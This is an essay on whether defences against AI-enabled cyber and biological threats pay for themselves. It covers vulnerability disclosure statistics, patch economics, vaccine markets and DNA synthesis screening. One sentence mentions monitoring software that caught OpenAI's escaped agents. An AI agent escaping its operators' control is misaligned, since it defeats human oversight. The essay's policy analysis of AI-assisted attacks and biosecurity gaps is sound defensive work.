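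Demand for some defences also disappears between crises. If a vaccine plant costs $10 million a year to keep ready and outbreaks come once every ten years, it has to earn $100 million in the outbreak year to cover its standby costs, plus the cost of making the vaccine. That is when the public will be least willing to tolerate high prices. Companies' demand for their own protection is not much steadier. Khalid cites a Europol study that found many chief executives put off major investments in AI security until attackers had hit their own company. They tend to think rivals are more likely targets, and the money saved by preventing an attack never shows up in the accounts.

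### How much of the value do innovators keep?

Inventors often keep little of the value they create, and not only in defensive technology. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* reports an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that, since the Second World War, innovators in American business outside farming have captured only about 2.2% of the total gain from their innovations. He derived this figure from an initial share of about 7% that shrinks over time.

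This figure isn't an estimate of s × b, because Nordhaus subtracts the cost of producing the innovations before dividing up the gain. An innovator who keeps 2.2% of that gain has already covered those costs. The figure is also an average across the whole economy, and it can't include inventions that nobody developed because they looked unprofitable.

Cafe Hayek's *What a Bargain!* (2004), a post on an economics blog, presents the estimate as good news because society pays innovators only about $2.20 for every $100 of benefit, and they still innovate. One explanation it takes from Nordhaus is that innovators are too optimistic about their chances. If so, some defences will get built even when the expected profit doesn't justify them. But that is an uncertain way to supply something people urgently need, and founders can be optimistic about general-purpose AI too.

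The gap was much larger for Covid-19 vaccines. In *Market design to accelerate COVID-19 vaccine supply*, Castillo and colleagues (2021) estimated that capacity to produce 3 billion courses a year would bring the world $17.4 trillion of benefits, or more than $5,800 per course. Manufacturers were selling courses for between $6 and $40, less than 1% of that.

That comparison exaggerates the problem for a manufacturer deciding whether to add another factory to those that already exist. So Castillo and colleagues also estimated the value of adding capacity for another billion courses a year. The added capacity would complete widespread immunization more than four months earlier and bring extra benefits of $576 to $989 per course. Prices were between about 0.6% and 7% of those benefits, so a factory that cost $100 per course would have lost its owner money even though its benefits to the world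 far exceeded its cost.

The price also gave manufacturers little reason to deliver quickly. If a government pays the same amount for a course delivered next month as for one delivered next year, a manufacturer can fill the order more slowly from one factory. Building a second factory brings the money in sooner, but most of the benefit goes to people who would otherwise have caught the disease while waiting.

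These mid-pandemic estimates depend on how lives and lost economic output are valued. But even if they were ten times too high, extra capacity would still be worth more than the highest price. They support Nielsen's complaint that the vaccine makers captured almost none of the value. He also suggests that the world would be better off in the long run if they had made ten times the profit. Paying more for doses that were coming anyway would only have moved money from taxpayers to shareholders. The world would gain if the expectation of such profits led manufacturers to build more factories before the next pandemic.

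### When defence sells without help

A defence is most likely to pay for itself if it prevents frequent losses, the buyer bears those losses, and the buyer can see whether it works. Frequent losses sustain demand between disasters and make quality easier to judge. A shop that suffers ten thefts a month will know within weeks whether a new lock has cut them to two. But if a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, a customer with a useless defence still has a 90% chance of getting through ten years without one. A defence that halved the risk would raise that chance to only 95%, so the customer would learn almost nothing from those ten years about whether the defence works.

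Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, comes fairly close to meeting these conditions. Surnow reports that the casino operator Caesars paid $15 million to attackers in 2023, and that victims also face disruption, legal fees and the cost of recovery. The company that could have bought better protection bears much of this loss. She also reports that shares in several security companies rose in the months after Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to a model that is very good at finding software flaws. This shows that investors expect customers to pay for protection, but not that the protection will reach everyone who needs it. Surnow expects small firms to suffer most, partly because they may be unable to afford the best tools or the staff to use them.

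Markets arguably already supply a good deal of safety. In Gordon and Loeb's example, a company that spends the right amount still lets half of all attacks through, so a successful attack doesn't prove that anyone spent too little. The American banks in Anderson's study protected their cash machines because fraud cost them money, and insurers run laboratories that test equipment for their member companies. In Varian's city, the people who do no work still get some protection from the citizen who builds the wall, though less than they should.

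Varian also considers an attacker who chooses how much effort to make. If the defender has more to gain relative to the cost of effort than the attacker does, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to deter him. A company may therefore be able to protect itself from thieves without making its systems impossible to break into, because thieves want a profit. This is less reassuring when the attacker is a terrorist who values destruction for its own sake, or an AI agent for which another attempt costs almost nothing.

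The case for leaving defence to the market is strongest for ordinary crime and accidents, and weakest for a disaster that has never happened and would ruin people who bought nothing. Some products protect against both. A company has good reason to buy monitoring software to catch ordinary thieves, and Hugging Face's monitoring also caught OpenAI's escaped agents. Money spent on preventing everyday losses can also fund protection against rare ones, provided that the same product works against both.

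## Does defence against AI-enabled cyberattacks pay for itself?

Of the defences against AI risk, cyber defence probably has the best chance of paying for itself. Attacks are common, victims bear much of the loss, and a company can count its break-ins before and after it buys a product. In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Benjamin Murphy and Twm Stone cite a projection by the research firm Gartner that cyber defence spending would reach $213 billion in 2025. That total includes ordinary security products as well as AI-based ones. A customer can also spend a lot on finding flaws and still be exposed because nobody has fixed them.

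### From a flaw to an installed repair

Finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone by itself. Someone has to confirm that it is real, judge how serious it is and report it to the program's maintainers. The maintainers have to write a fix, check that it doesn't break anything else and publish it, and then every user has to install it. By convention, the finder keeps the details secret for 90 days or until about 45 days after the fix is published, whichever is sooner, to give users time to update.

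| Step | Who usually pays | What the payer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the flaw | The software's maker, a government, an AI developer or a freelance researcher | Safer software, or a reward of hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars |
| Confirming it | The finder, or the maintainers if the report arrives unchecked | Very little |
| Writing and testing the repair | The software's maker, which may be a company or a few volunteers | A company keeps its customers; volunteers usually get thanks |
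| Installing the repair | Every user separately | Protection for the user and, to some extent, for others |

A large technology company that runs its own software pays for every step of a repair and gets much of the benefit. Elsewhere, a repair depends on several groups with different budgets, and some have no budget.

### How cheap has it become to find and repair flaws?

In DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, seven teams built systems that had to find and repair software flaws without human help. The organisers planted flaws in real open-source projects (programs whose code anyone can read and reuse) totalling 54 million lines of code.

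The seven competing systems together found 54 of 63 planted flaws (86%) and repaired 43 (68%), according to *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care*, published by ARPA-H, the US government's health research agency. In the semifinal a year earlier, the figures were 37% and 25%. The organisers had first announced 77% and 61% on stage, because they were then counting 70 planted flaws. The *International AI Safety Report* attributes the 77% to a single system, but it was the combined result of all seven, so a defender with only one of them would probably have found fewer flaws.

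The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. CyberScoop reported that they repaired 11 of the 12 in Java programs and none of the six in C programs. This is a serious gap, because a lot of the software that other programs depend on is written in C.

DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. The cost per repaired flaw was higher because, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, a successful task could also be demonstrating that a flaw exists or assessing somebody else's report, and several teams could succeed at the same task. In the final, the teams spent $359,000 on computing and AI models, or about $6,600 for each of the 43 planted and 11 real flaws they repaired. That is still cheap for a serious flaw compared with the rewards companies pay.

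Neither figure includes the cost of developing the systems. DARPA (2024) offered $29.5 million in prizes and required finalists to agree to release their systems. A company that charged $152 per task above the running cost would need about 194,000 sales to recover the same amount. The government paid for development, so nobody had to recover that cost from customers, and the tools stayed in use. According to daily.dev, one of them has since found 62 flaws in 26 projects.

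### What happened to the flaws that Glasswing found

Project Glasswing is a much larger test of the whole process. In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release to the public. In June it added about 150 more in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that for most partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. Giving priority to such organisations is a reasonable way to ration a dangerous tool, but it almost inevitably leaves out small ones.

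Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software in the first weeks. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

Anthropic also used its models to search open-source software, where progress has been much slower. The running count in Anthropic (2026) stood as follows on 2 November.

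| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, including some unchecked | 5,087 |
| Repaired, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 |

So maintainers had repaired about 12% of the flaws reported to them. In May they had repaired 97 of 1,596, or 6%, according to *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), which copied the figures from the same page. The share doubled in five months, but the number of reported flaws still waiting for a repair tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,500. Anthropic counts a repair when maintainers release it, so a counted repair may not have reached many users.

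Outsiders dispute these numbers. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by Patrick Garrity, found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. VulnCheck sells information about software flaws, so it has an interest in how people see rival sources. The ledger covers only about a fifth of the findings, and Anthropic updates it irregularly. Garrity also traced 442 official flaw records to Anthropic's work, which suggests that 217 is too low, although a record doesn't prove that a repair exists. After the first results, the security expert Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures they couldn't check. The ledger has since made it possible to check some of them.

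Many of the reports were also less valuable than they looked. The volunteers behind curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports and confirmed six as minor flaws, with nine still to assess. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) compared severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them as serious, and the maintainers 51.3%. Anthropic pays outside firms to check some findings first, but it sent more than 3,000 directly to maintainers, who have to spend time checking even the worthless ones.

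By November, Anthropic had marked about 1,650 findings as duplicates. The developers of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, have also seen researchers independently find several flaws that AI tools had already identified. This duplication wastes effort, but it is encouraging because defence works better when attackers and defenders find the same flaws.

Companies have repaired their own code much faster than volunteers have repaired open-source code. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning product, customers used a publicly available model to repair over 2,100 flaws. Over a longer period, volunteers had repaired 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to the companies owning their code, whereas open-source repairs usually need a volunteer and a formal disclosure process. The model in the previous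 section predicts this difference, since a company bears more of the loss from a flaw in its own code. But the comparison isn't controlled. The companies chose what to scan, the 2,100 flaws weren't all serious, and many of the volunteers were still within their 90 days.

Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) says that business customers pay the normal usage rate to scan their code with its stronger successor model, Mythos 5. For open-source security, by contrast, Anthropic has donated $4 million and promised $35 million in Claude credits. Credits can pay for writing and testing repairs as well as for finding more flaws. But some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down its reports because they had too little time to write repairs, and credits don't cover volunteers' living expenses.

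OpenAI has similar programmes. When it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it said it would use one of them, Daybreak, to widen access to the model and loosen its restrictions on cybersecurity work. Another, Patch the Planet, helps to secure open-source software. In CyberScoop's *Why blocking AI models won't stop the cyber threats they create* (2026), Jessica Ji and Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University welcome such efforts but expect them to be limited. AI companies have some reason to help, because they want good publicity and depend on much of the same software as everyone else, but protecting a whole country isn't their job.

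### Repairs that nobody installs

AI has also greatly increased the number of security fixes users have to install. According to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), Microsoft issued more than 5,100 between January and November 2026, including over 1,400 in October alone. In 2025 it averaged about 100 a month. Every company that uses the software has to decide which fixes to test first. It can start with flaws that criminals are known to be exploiting, which were only about 200 of the 95,000 recorded that year, but exploitation becomes known only after someone has been attacked.

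Meanwhile, attackers need less time. Surnow reports that the average time between a flaw being published and being used in an attack fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 1.5 days in 2026. Google found that at least one group of attackers can now turn a newly released patch into a working attack without any human involvement, according to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026). Canonical, which makes the Ubuntu operating system, has responded by letting paying customers install AI-written patches before its engineers finish testing them. These customers can choose between the risk of a break-in while they wait and the risk that a patch that is not fully tested crashes their systems.

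Many organisations are much slower than that. Murphy and Stone, who call them "trailing-edge organizations", cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 19% had given staff any security training in the past year. An ARPA-H official quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON* said healthcare takes an average of 491 days to repair a flaw, compared with 60 to 90 days in other sectors.

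Large organisations fall behind too. In March 2017, the American credit agency Equifax learned of a serious flaw in software it used, and its staff installed the repair within days but missed one old application. Attackers got in through that application in May and stole records on about 148 million Americans. Equifax took 76 days to notice. An audit years earlier had recommended automatic updates and a complete list of the company's software, but Equifax hadn't acted on it in time.

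Murphy and Stone think that neglecting security has often been a reasonable gamble. There are many more vulnerable companies than skilled criminals, so most companies escape notice. In an invented example, an attack takes $20,000 of skilled labour and succeeds one time in ten, so it is worth attempting only if success brings in more than $200,000. If AI cuts the cost to $500, any victim who would pay more than $5,000 becomes worth attacking. AI may also make attackers harder to identify, so fewer of them would fear prison.

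More attacks should bring security companies more customers, but probably not in time to prevent the damage. Organisations with lagging security tend to spend on it only after an attack, and if many of them try to hire experts at once, there won't be enough. Improvements can also take years. Equifax had already spent two years on a plan to modernise its security when attackers got in.

AI could help with some of this work. A program that tracked every machine on a network would probably have found the application Equifax missed. But Murphy and Stone point out that every company's network is different, so somebody has to fit such a tool to each one and then pay to keep it running. In the model, this raises the cost C for each customer. A tool that reviews code is easier to sell, because programmers everywhere use the same few languages.

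Power companies and hospitals can't always install software fixes. Ji and Lohn describe critical infrastructure as fragile, short of staff and required to run continuously, so a fix that causes a shutdown could do as much harm as an attack. Some users also have to wait for their suppliers. In 2014, the developers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption program, fixed a flaw known as Heartbleed, and many websites installed the fix quickly. But makers of industrial control systems had built OpenSSL into their own products, and had to test and release new versions. That took weeks, and products whose manufacturers had gone out of business never got a fix.

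### Who bears the losses?

A large attack can cost a company hundreds of millions of dollars, but Surnow points out that an attack that spreads through several companies can cost an economy billions. When criminals shut down Colonial Pipeline in 2021, the company paid a ransom of $4.4 million as well as the repair bill. The shutdown also affected people outside the company, as drivers across the American South rushed to buy petrol and had to queue for it.

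Equifax eventually paid for a lot of the damage. Surnow puts its short-term costs at $221.5 million, its legal settlements at $575 million to $700 million, and its court-ordered security improvements at $1 billion or more. Courts and regulators imposed most of these costs. Without them, Equifax would have borne a much smaller share of the loss and had much less reason to buy better security.

A more extreme case is the WannaCry attack of 2017, which spread from machine to machine, locking files and demanding payment. It did more than $4 billion of damage, even though Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier. The attackers collected only about $250,000, or one dollar for every $16,000 of damage. A company that judges its risk by what attackers could gain will therefore spend too little on defence.

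### When attackers break even before defenders

Gervais and Zhou (2025), in *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation*, compared what attackers and defenders could earn from the same search for flaws in smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold money and pay it out automatically. If one contract in a thousand has a usable flaw, an attacker who scans contracts with AI breaks even when each flaw is worth about $6,000, while a defender needs each flaw to be worth about $60,000.

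Attackers and defenders can have the same tools and costs. If a flaw earns its finder $6,000 and one contract in a thousand has a flaw, a scan breaks even at a cost of $6. But an attacker who finds a flaw can take all the money, while an honest finder gets a reward, typically around a tenth of the amount at risk. The honest finder therefore needs about ten times as much money at stake to break even. In the model's terms, b is close to 100% because the contract's owner bears the whole loss, but s is only about 10%.

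| Finder's share of the money at risk | Value needed to break even |
|---|---|
| 100% (attacker) | $6,000 |
| 50% | $12,000 |
| 10% (usual reward) | $60,000 |

This problem affects freelance defenders who live on rewards more than it affects defence as a whole. An owner with more than $6,000 in a contract has good reason to pay $6 for a scan, since a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $6,000 costs him $6 on average. He also has to scan only his own contract, while the attacker has to search through a thousand. The danger is greatest for contracts whose owners have stopped monitoring them.

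The comparison also depends on how easily a thief can turn a flaw into money. A thief who steals from a smart contract gains roughly what the owner loses, whereas the WannaCry attackers captured almost none of the $4 billion in damage they caused. If most attackers were like them, a 10% reward would give honest finders the stronger incentive, but only if it were based on the total damage. In practice, nobody has a budget for rewards based on everyone's losses.

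### Proving that software is safe

Programmers can use formal verification, which is mathematical proof that a program does what its specification says, instead of finding flaws one by one. If the specification is right and the hardware works as the proof assumes, no attacker can find an error of a kind the proof rules out, however good their tools are. This protection lasts until somebody changes the code, and users don't have to keep installing patches for those errors.

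The main obstacle to proving software correct has been the labour it takes. *seL4* (Klein et al., 2009) describes a correctness proof for the core of an operating system, about 8,700 lines of C. The proof took 11 person-years, and developing tools and methods that other projects could reuse took another nine. At the proof's rate of about 800 lines per person-year, the 54 million lines in DARPA's contest would take nearly 70,000 person-years. Klein and colleagues expected a second system of this kind to need only about six person-years of proof.

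AI should reduce this cost considerably, because writing proofs is slow work but a simple program can check them. A hundred failed attempts by an AI system use only computing time. People still have to decide what the software should do and state it precisely, which may become the larger part of the cost. Old programs are even harder to verify, because nobody may remember exactly what they were supposed to do. Murphy and Stone also noted in 2025 that AI was much worse at reworking old code than at writing new code.

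A cheaper option is to rewrite programs in a memory-safe language, which prevents mistakes such as writing data past the end of the space reserved for it. This guarantees much less than formal verification, but most of the officially recorded flaws on Anthropic's dashboard involve memory errors of this general kind. Anthropic lists such rewriting as one use of Mythos, and part of its $35 million fund is for making projects resistant to whole classes of attack.

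The customers for formal verification have mostly been organisations for which a failure would be very expensive, or which can spread the cost of verification over many users. DARPA paid to have seL4 installed on an unmanned helicopter, and Amazon has verified parts of the encryption code used in its cloud services. Murphy and Stone expect well-equipped technology companies to quickly turn new research of this sort into their own projects. Their customers then benefit without having to understand the research.

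A proof also has an unusual commercial advantage because buyers can check it. Akerlof argued that buyers of used cars won't pay for quality they can't see, and Anderson applied this argument to security products. A buyer with the code and the proof can run the checker to confirm that they match, which nobody can do with a supplier's promise that its software is secure. The buyer still needs an expert to judge whether the specification covers their concerns.

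### A bank, a hospital and a volunteer project

The previous section's model can show how much the market differs from one customer to another. The figures below are rough guesses for one year, chosen to illustrate the differences.

| | Large bank | Small hospital | Volunteer project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented (L) | $50 million | $2 million | $100 million |
| Buyer's share of the loss (b) | 80% | 25% | About 0% |
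| Seller's share of the benefit (s) | 25% | 20% | 0% |
| Seller's revenue | $10 million | $100,000 | $0 |
| Cost of the defence (C) | $2 million | $150,000 | $500,000 |
| Seller's profit | $8 million | −$50,000 | −$500,000 |
| Society's net gain | $48 million | $1.85 million | $99.5 million |

Banks are excellent customers for cyber defence because they bear much of the loss when criminals steal money, and they see enough attempts to judge whether a product works. One of Anthropic's partner banks used Mythos Preview to help stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* notes that major banks can also afford skilled staff to watch for attacks around the clock, so they can put a good tool to use. A bank would not bear all the losses from a long failure, however, because its customers and other banks would also be hurt.

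The hospital's b is much lower because patients bear a large part of the harm when it has to cancel operations. Its s is a little lower than the bank's because it has less money to spend. The cost is high relative to the benefit because somebody has to fit the product to old equipment without interrupting care. But the hospital is close to being a profitable customer. The seller would break even if the cost fell to $100,000, or if the hospital bore 37.5% of the loss. A cheap service that protected many hospitals in the same way might break even.

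Volunteer software projects are the worst customers for defensive tools, although protecting them does the most good. If their code has a flaw, the losses fall on the companies and people who use it. The volunteers have no budget, and protection also takes up their time because they have to read the reports. A better product wouldn't change this, because the volunteers would still receive none of the benefit.

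The project's users could pay instead. Suppose a thousand companies use the code and each bears 0.05% of the $100 million loss, or $50,000. If 40 of them each paid a quarter of that, they would cover the $500,000 cost. But each would prefer to leave it to the others, as in Varian's city. Anthropic has promised to scan any open-source package it adopts in future, as a large user might do for its own protection, but a volunteer will still have to deal with the results.

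## Does defence against AI-enabled biological threats pay for itself?

Banks see attempted fraud every week, but biological attacks are so rare that customers can't learn from experience whether a defence works. The deadliest in modern American history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*. Defenders worry most about far larger events. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), the biologist Steph Guerra discusses planning for events at least ten times the scale of Covid-19, which killed about 7 million people by the confirmed count. No attacker has caused a pandemic that bad, though natural ones have occurred, such as the flu of 1918, so the expected harm L is mostly a guess.

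It is also unclear how much AI has raised the risk so far. In the largest randomized trial, 153 biology novices spent eight weeks doing laboratory experiments, and some of the novices had help from mid-2025 language models. The models gave no substantial help with the full set of tasks needed to make a virus, but the people who had them did better on 16 of 17 individual tasks. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) reports these results. Its writers work at Sentinel Bio, which helped fund the trial, and they would bet that this is the last null result of its kind. Models have improved a lot since the trial.

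A company that sells biological defence therefore needs customers who want the product for some other reason, or it needs a government.

### Clean air and masks

Air cleaning has the best chance of finding ordinary customers, because it also works on flu and colds. Filters trap the particles that carry germs, and ultraviolet lamps damage the germs so that they can't infect anyone. Conventional germicidal lamps can burn skin and eyes, so installers point them at the ceiling or hide them in ducts. Far-ultraviolet lamps use a shorter wavelength, about 222 nanometres, which hardly gets past the dead outer layer of the skin, so they can shine into occupied rooms. They also produce some ozone, which may build up in poorly ventilated rooms.

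Eadie and colleagues (2022) found that five far-ultraviolet lamps cut airborne bacteria by about 98% in a room-sized test chamber, even while a machine kept spraying in more. The evidence from real buildings is much weaker. When Shoubridge and colleagues (2025) switched ultraviolet air cleaners on and off in Australian care homes, their main comparison showed no clear drop in respiratory infections, although another analysis of the same trial suggested about 12% fewer over the whole study. Part of the reason may be that people who sit close together can infect each other before any device has cleaned the air between them.

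An employer who buys air cleaners saves on sick days and, in some places, also gets relief from wildfire smoke. But in a rented office, the landlord usually owns the ventilation, while the tenant employs the people who fall ill. A landlord who can't charge more for cleaner air has a b close to zero, even if the whole building would benefit.

Masks are cheaper and easier to test. A disposable N95 mask costs about a dollar and filters out at least 95% of test particles, provided it fits. A reusable rubber one costs a few tens of dollars and lasts for years with new filters. Builders and factory workers buy both kinds to protect against dust, so manufacturers don't depend entirely on pandemics for sales. Getting the public to wear masks is harder. In a trial in Bangladesh by Abaluck and colleagues (2022), promoters gave out free masks in some villages and encouraged people to wear them. Proper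 mask-wearing rose from 13% to 42%, and symptomatic Covid infections fell by about 9%. More than half the people in those villages still didn't wear masks properly, so the trial measured the effect of the promotion campaign and is weak evidence of how well a good mask protects someone who wears it all day.

Relying on emergency demand is also risky for mask manufacturers. Prestige Ameritech, a Texas manufacturer, expanded during the 2009 flu pandemic and nearly failed when hospitals went back to cheaper imports. When Covid arrived, its owner was wary of expanding again without long-term contracts.

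### Finding an outbreak early

Laboratories can look for a virus in sewage in two ways. A targeted test, which is cheap and sensitive, detects a virus chosen in advance. Sequencing reads the genetic material of everything in the sample, so it can detect an unexpected virus, but almost all of the material comes from harmless bacteria. If a new virus makes up one in 100 million of the fragments in a sample, a laboratory that reads a billion fragments will read about ten from the virus, at a cost on the order of $1,000 on the largest machines. If the virus is ten times rarer because the outbreak is at an earlier stage, the laboratory has to read ten times as many fragments to get the same signal. Earlier warning therefore costs more, and a city has to pay for it every week, even when there is no outbreak.

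Early warning works for known diseases. In 2022, British scientists found poliovirus in London's sewage before anyone there was paralysed, and the health service offered booster vaccines to the city's young children. Sewage testing also tracks flu and other common infections in ordinary years, so health agencies have a steady reason to pay for it. Almost nobody else does, because an outbreak warning is a public good, and a company that limited it to paying subscribers would defeat its purpose.

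Hospitals are better customers for sequencing than cities are. When a patient has a serious infection that the usual tests can't identify, sequencing a sample may reveal the cause and change the treatment. The hospital benefits immediately from its spending, and if many hospitals did this, they would also be more likely to notice a new disease. But the patients doctors would want to test first for an engineered virus may seem to have ordinary flu, and no hospital will sequence their samples for its own benefit.

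### Vaccines and antibodies

A vaccine prompts the immune system to recognise a pathogen, which takes a week or more. An antibody drug supplies antibodies directly, so it protects within hours, but the protection wears off and each dose is expensive.

Researchers can already design vaccines and antibody drugs quickly. Moderna designed its Covid vaccine within days of getting the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but regulators didn't authorise it until December. The drug company Eli Lilly gave its first Covid antibody to a patient in June 2020, and the US government later agreed to pay $375 million for 300,000 doses, or $1,250 each. By April 2021, new variants had made the drug so ineffective on its own that regulators withdrew its authorisation. AI may speed up design further and help to update antibodies when a virus changes. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*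 (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 different targets, an important early step in making a drug, and that Anthropic warned that such research abilities could help people make weapons. But testing and manufacturing Covid vaccines took most of 2020, so faster design would save only a small part of the wait.

Some vaccine makers can survive between pandemics by selling seasonal flu vaccine. A plant in North Carolina, which the US government helped to build, makes seasonal vaccine every year and can switch to a pandemic strain. An antibody against an engineered virus that doesn't exist yet has no such market, so a government is the only likely customer.

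### What happens when the government is the customer

The US government has been the main buyer of some biological defences for more than twenty years. In 2004, Congress created Project BioShield and gave it $5.6 billion to spend over ten years on vaccines and treatments against agents that could be used in an attack, such as anthrax and smallpox. Hardly anyone else would buy these products, so the government promised to buy them before they existed.

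The first big contract went to VaxGen, a small company that was to supply 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine for $877.5 million but would get almost none of the money until it delivered. VaxGen had trouble keeping the vaccine stable, missed a deadline to start a clinical trial, and lost the contract in December 2006. That same month, Congress set up BARDA, an agency that pays companies while they are still developing a product rather than only on delivery.

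Several companies have built businesses on selling vaccines and drugs to governments for biodefence. Emergent BioSolutions already had a licensed anthrax vaccine and became the main supplier. The *New York Times* reported in 2021 that in some years the vaccine had taken up nearly half the budget of the national stockpile. SIGA Technologies, which sells a smallpox drug mostly to governments, made a profit of about $59 million in 2024. Bavarian Nordic makes a smallpox vaccine and also sells vaccines to travellers, which gives it income in years without a large government order.

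BARDA helped pay for Achaogen to develop an antibiotic, but nobody arranged for the company to earn enough from the drug once it was approved. Regulators approved it in June 2018. Hospitals bought very little of it because doctors save new antibiotics for infections that nothing else will cure, and Achaogen filed for bankruptcy ten months after the approval.

BioShield's ten-year fund ran out in 2013, and Congress has since decided the amount year by year. A drug can easily take ten years to develop, so a company now has to start work without knowing whether there will be a budget when it finishes. Some of the legal authorities behind these programmes also expired in September 2023, when Congress failed to renew them on time. A stockpile also has to be paid for again whenever its contents expire. The United States had once held about 20 million doses of Bavarian Nordic's smallpox vaccine,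 which also works against mpox. When mpox began to spread in May 2022, the country had about 2,400 usable doses on hand.

The government can also cut budgets because it changes its mind. In August 2025, the US health department began winding down 22 BARDA projects on mRNA vaccines, worth nearly $500 million. Moderna and other large companies can survive such a decision because they have other customers, but a startup whose only product is for the stockpile may not.

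### Valthos and Red Queen Bio

Investors have put money into biological defence despite this record. PYMNTS's *OpenAI-Backed Valthos Raises $30 Million to Combat AI-Enabled Biological Threats* reports that Valthos announced its funding in October 2025, with OpenAI's startup fund, Lux Capital and Founders Fund among the investors. The company is building software for government and life-science experts, which would identify dangerous biological sequences and help update medicines against them. Its chief executive, Kathleen McMahon, used to run the life sciences business at Palantir, which sells a great deal of software to governments.

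Red Queen Bio designs antibody drugs with AI. OpenAI led its first funding round, of $15 million, in late 2025, and its total funding had reached $36 million by September 2026, according to Under30CEO, a business advice site and a fairly weak source for the larger figure. Red Queen Bio's customers are governments and health systems, according to the same site.

Neither account mentions any sales. Both companies are private and don't have to publish their revenue, so outsiders can't tell whether either has any. Some investors evidently expect a customer to appear, or have other reasons to invest. OpenAI is an unusual investor because it would have a lot to lose if somebody used its models to start an epidemic.

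These are also small sums by the standards of the field. In 2006, the US government agreed to pay Human Genome Sciences $165 million for 20,000 doses of an anthrax antibody, about $8,250 a dose. Red Queen Bio's entire funding is about a fifth of that order. It may be enough to design and test antibodies in the laboratory, but probably not to take one through large trials and build a stockpile. Valthos has an easier path, because software needs no factory and drug companies might pay for it outside emergencies.

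### Why a DNA supplier loses by screening alone

Laboratories buy synthetic DNA by sending a sequence to a supplier, which makes the DNA and ships it to them. By joining enough pieces in the right order, a skilled person can build a virus without a sample of it. The materials for a poliovirus cost $300,000 in 2002. IFP puts today's price below $1,000.

Screening is meant to stop suppliers from filling dangerous DNA orders. A computer compares the ordered sequence with known pathogens and toxins, and the supplier checks who the customer is. If something looks wrong, staff investigate the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Sentinel Bio and its research partners assessed more than 200 other places to intervene, from pipettes to safety cabinets, and found none as promising, because a DNA order identifies both the customer and the sequence they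 want.

Screening software is cheap, and some of it is free. Checking customers costs more. IFP cites a study in which a human reviewer cost $14.04 per customer and an AI-assisted check cost $1.18. A typical order for a gene costs between $70 and $210, so the manual check adds between 7% and 20% to a new customer's first order, and the AI-assisted one adds less than 2%. Screening also delays some orders and causes suppliers to lose others. Jason Gammack, in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, writes that suppliers who skip it "may win the order". He runs Ansa Biotechnologies, which makes DNA and screens it, so he would benefit from a rule that forced his rivals to screen too. But the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) also says that companies that don't screen have the advantage.

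The supplier gets almost nothing in return for screening. If somebody makes a weapon from its DNA, the supplier suffers only if investigators can trace the DNA back to it, which is difficult unless suppliers keep good records. Otherwise the harm falls on the public, and b is close to zero. Even so, many large suppliers screen voluntarily. *Competitive Compliance* (Hovde, Weathers and Franz, 2026) cites an estimate that about 20% of orders still go unscreened.

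An attacker would look for that 20%. The IFP report describes how its authors had a short fragment of the Ebola genome delivered to their shared office, and nobody asked them any questions. But the report argues that if the attacker can't tell which suppliers screen, a single careless supplier doesn't ruin everyone else's work the way one low stretch does in Varian's wall. The following example, with invented numbers, shows why. Suppliers that screen catch 90% of dangerous orders, and the attacker chooses a supplier at random.

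| Share of suppliers that screen | Attacker's chance if police stop him when he is first caught | Attacker's chance if he can try a second time |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 82% | 97% |
| 50% | 55% | 80% |
| 80% | 28% | 48% |
| 100% | 10% | 19% |

If the attacker can try twice, the first fifth of suppliers to start screening reduce his chance of success by only 3 percentage points, while the last fifth reduce it by 29. This makes gradual, voluntary adoption a poor investment until most suppliers have joined. It also makes reporting an order to the police about as valuable as blocking it. IFP describes a more detailed model, built with the biotechnologist Rocco Casagrande, in which protection similarly improves quickly once more than half of suppliers screen. IFP sets a target of 80%.

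They compare screening with LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that let American police track stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities that introduced it, even though fewer than 2% of cars had one, because thieves couldn't tell which cars those were. The economists Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt estimated in 1998 that the owners who paid for LoJack received less than a tenth of its total benefit, which is a rare measurement of something close to b. But the comparison is too hopeful in one way, because a professional car thief steals many cars and will eventually take one with a transmitter, whereas a terrorist needs to succeed only once.

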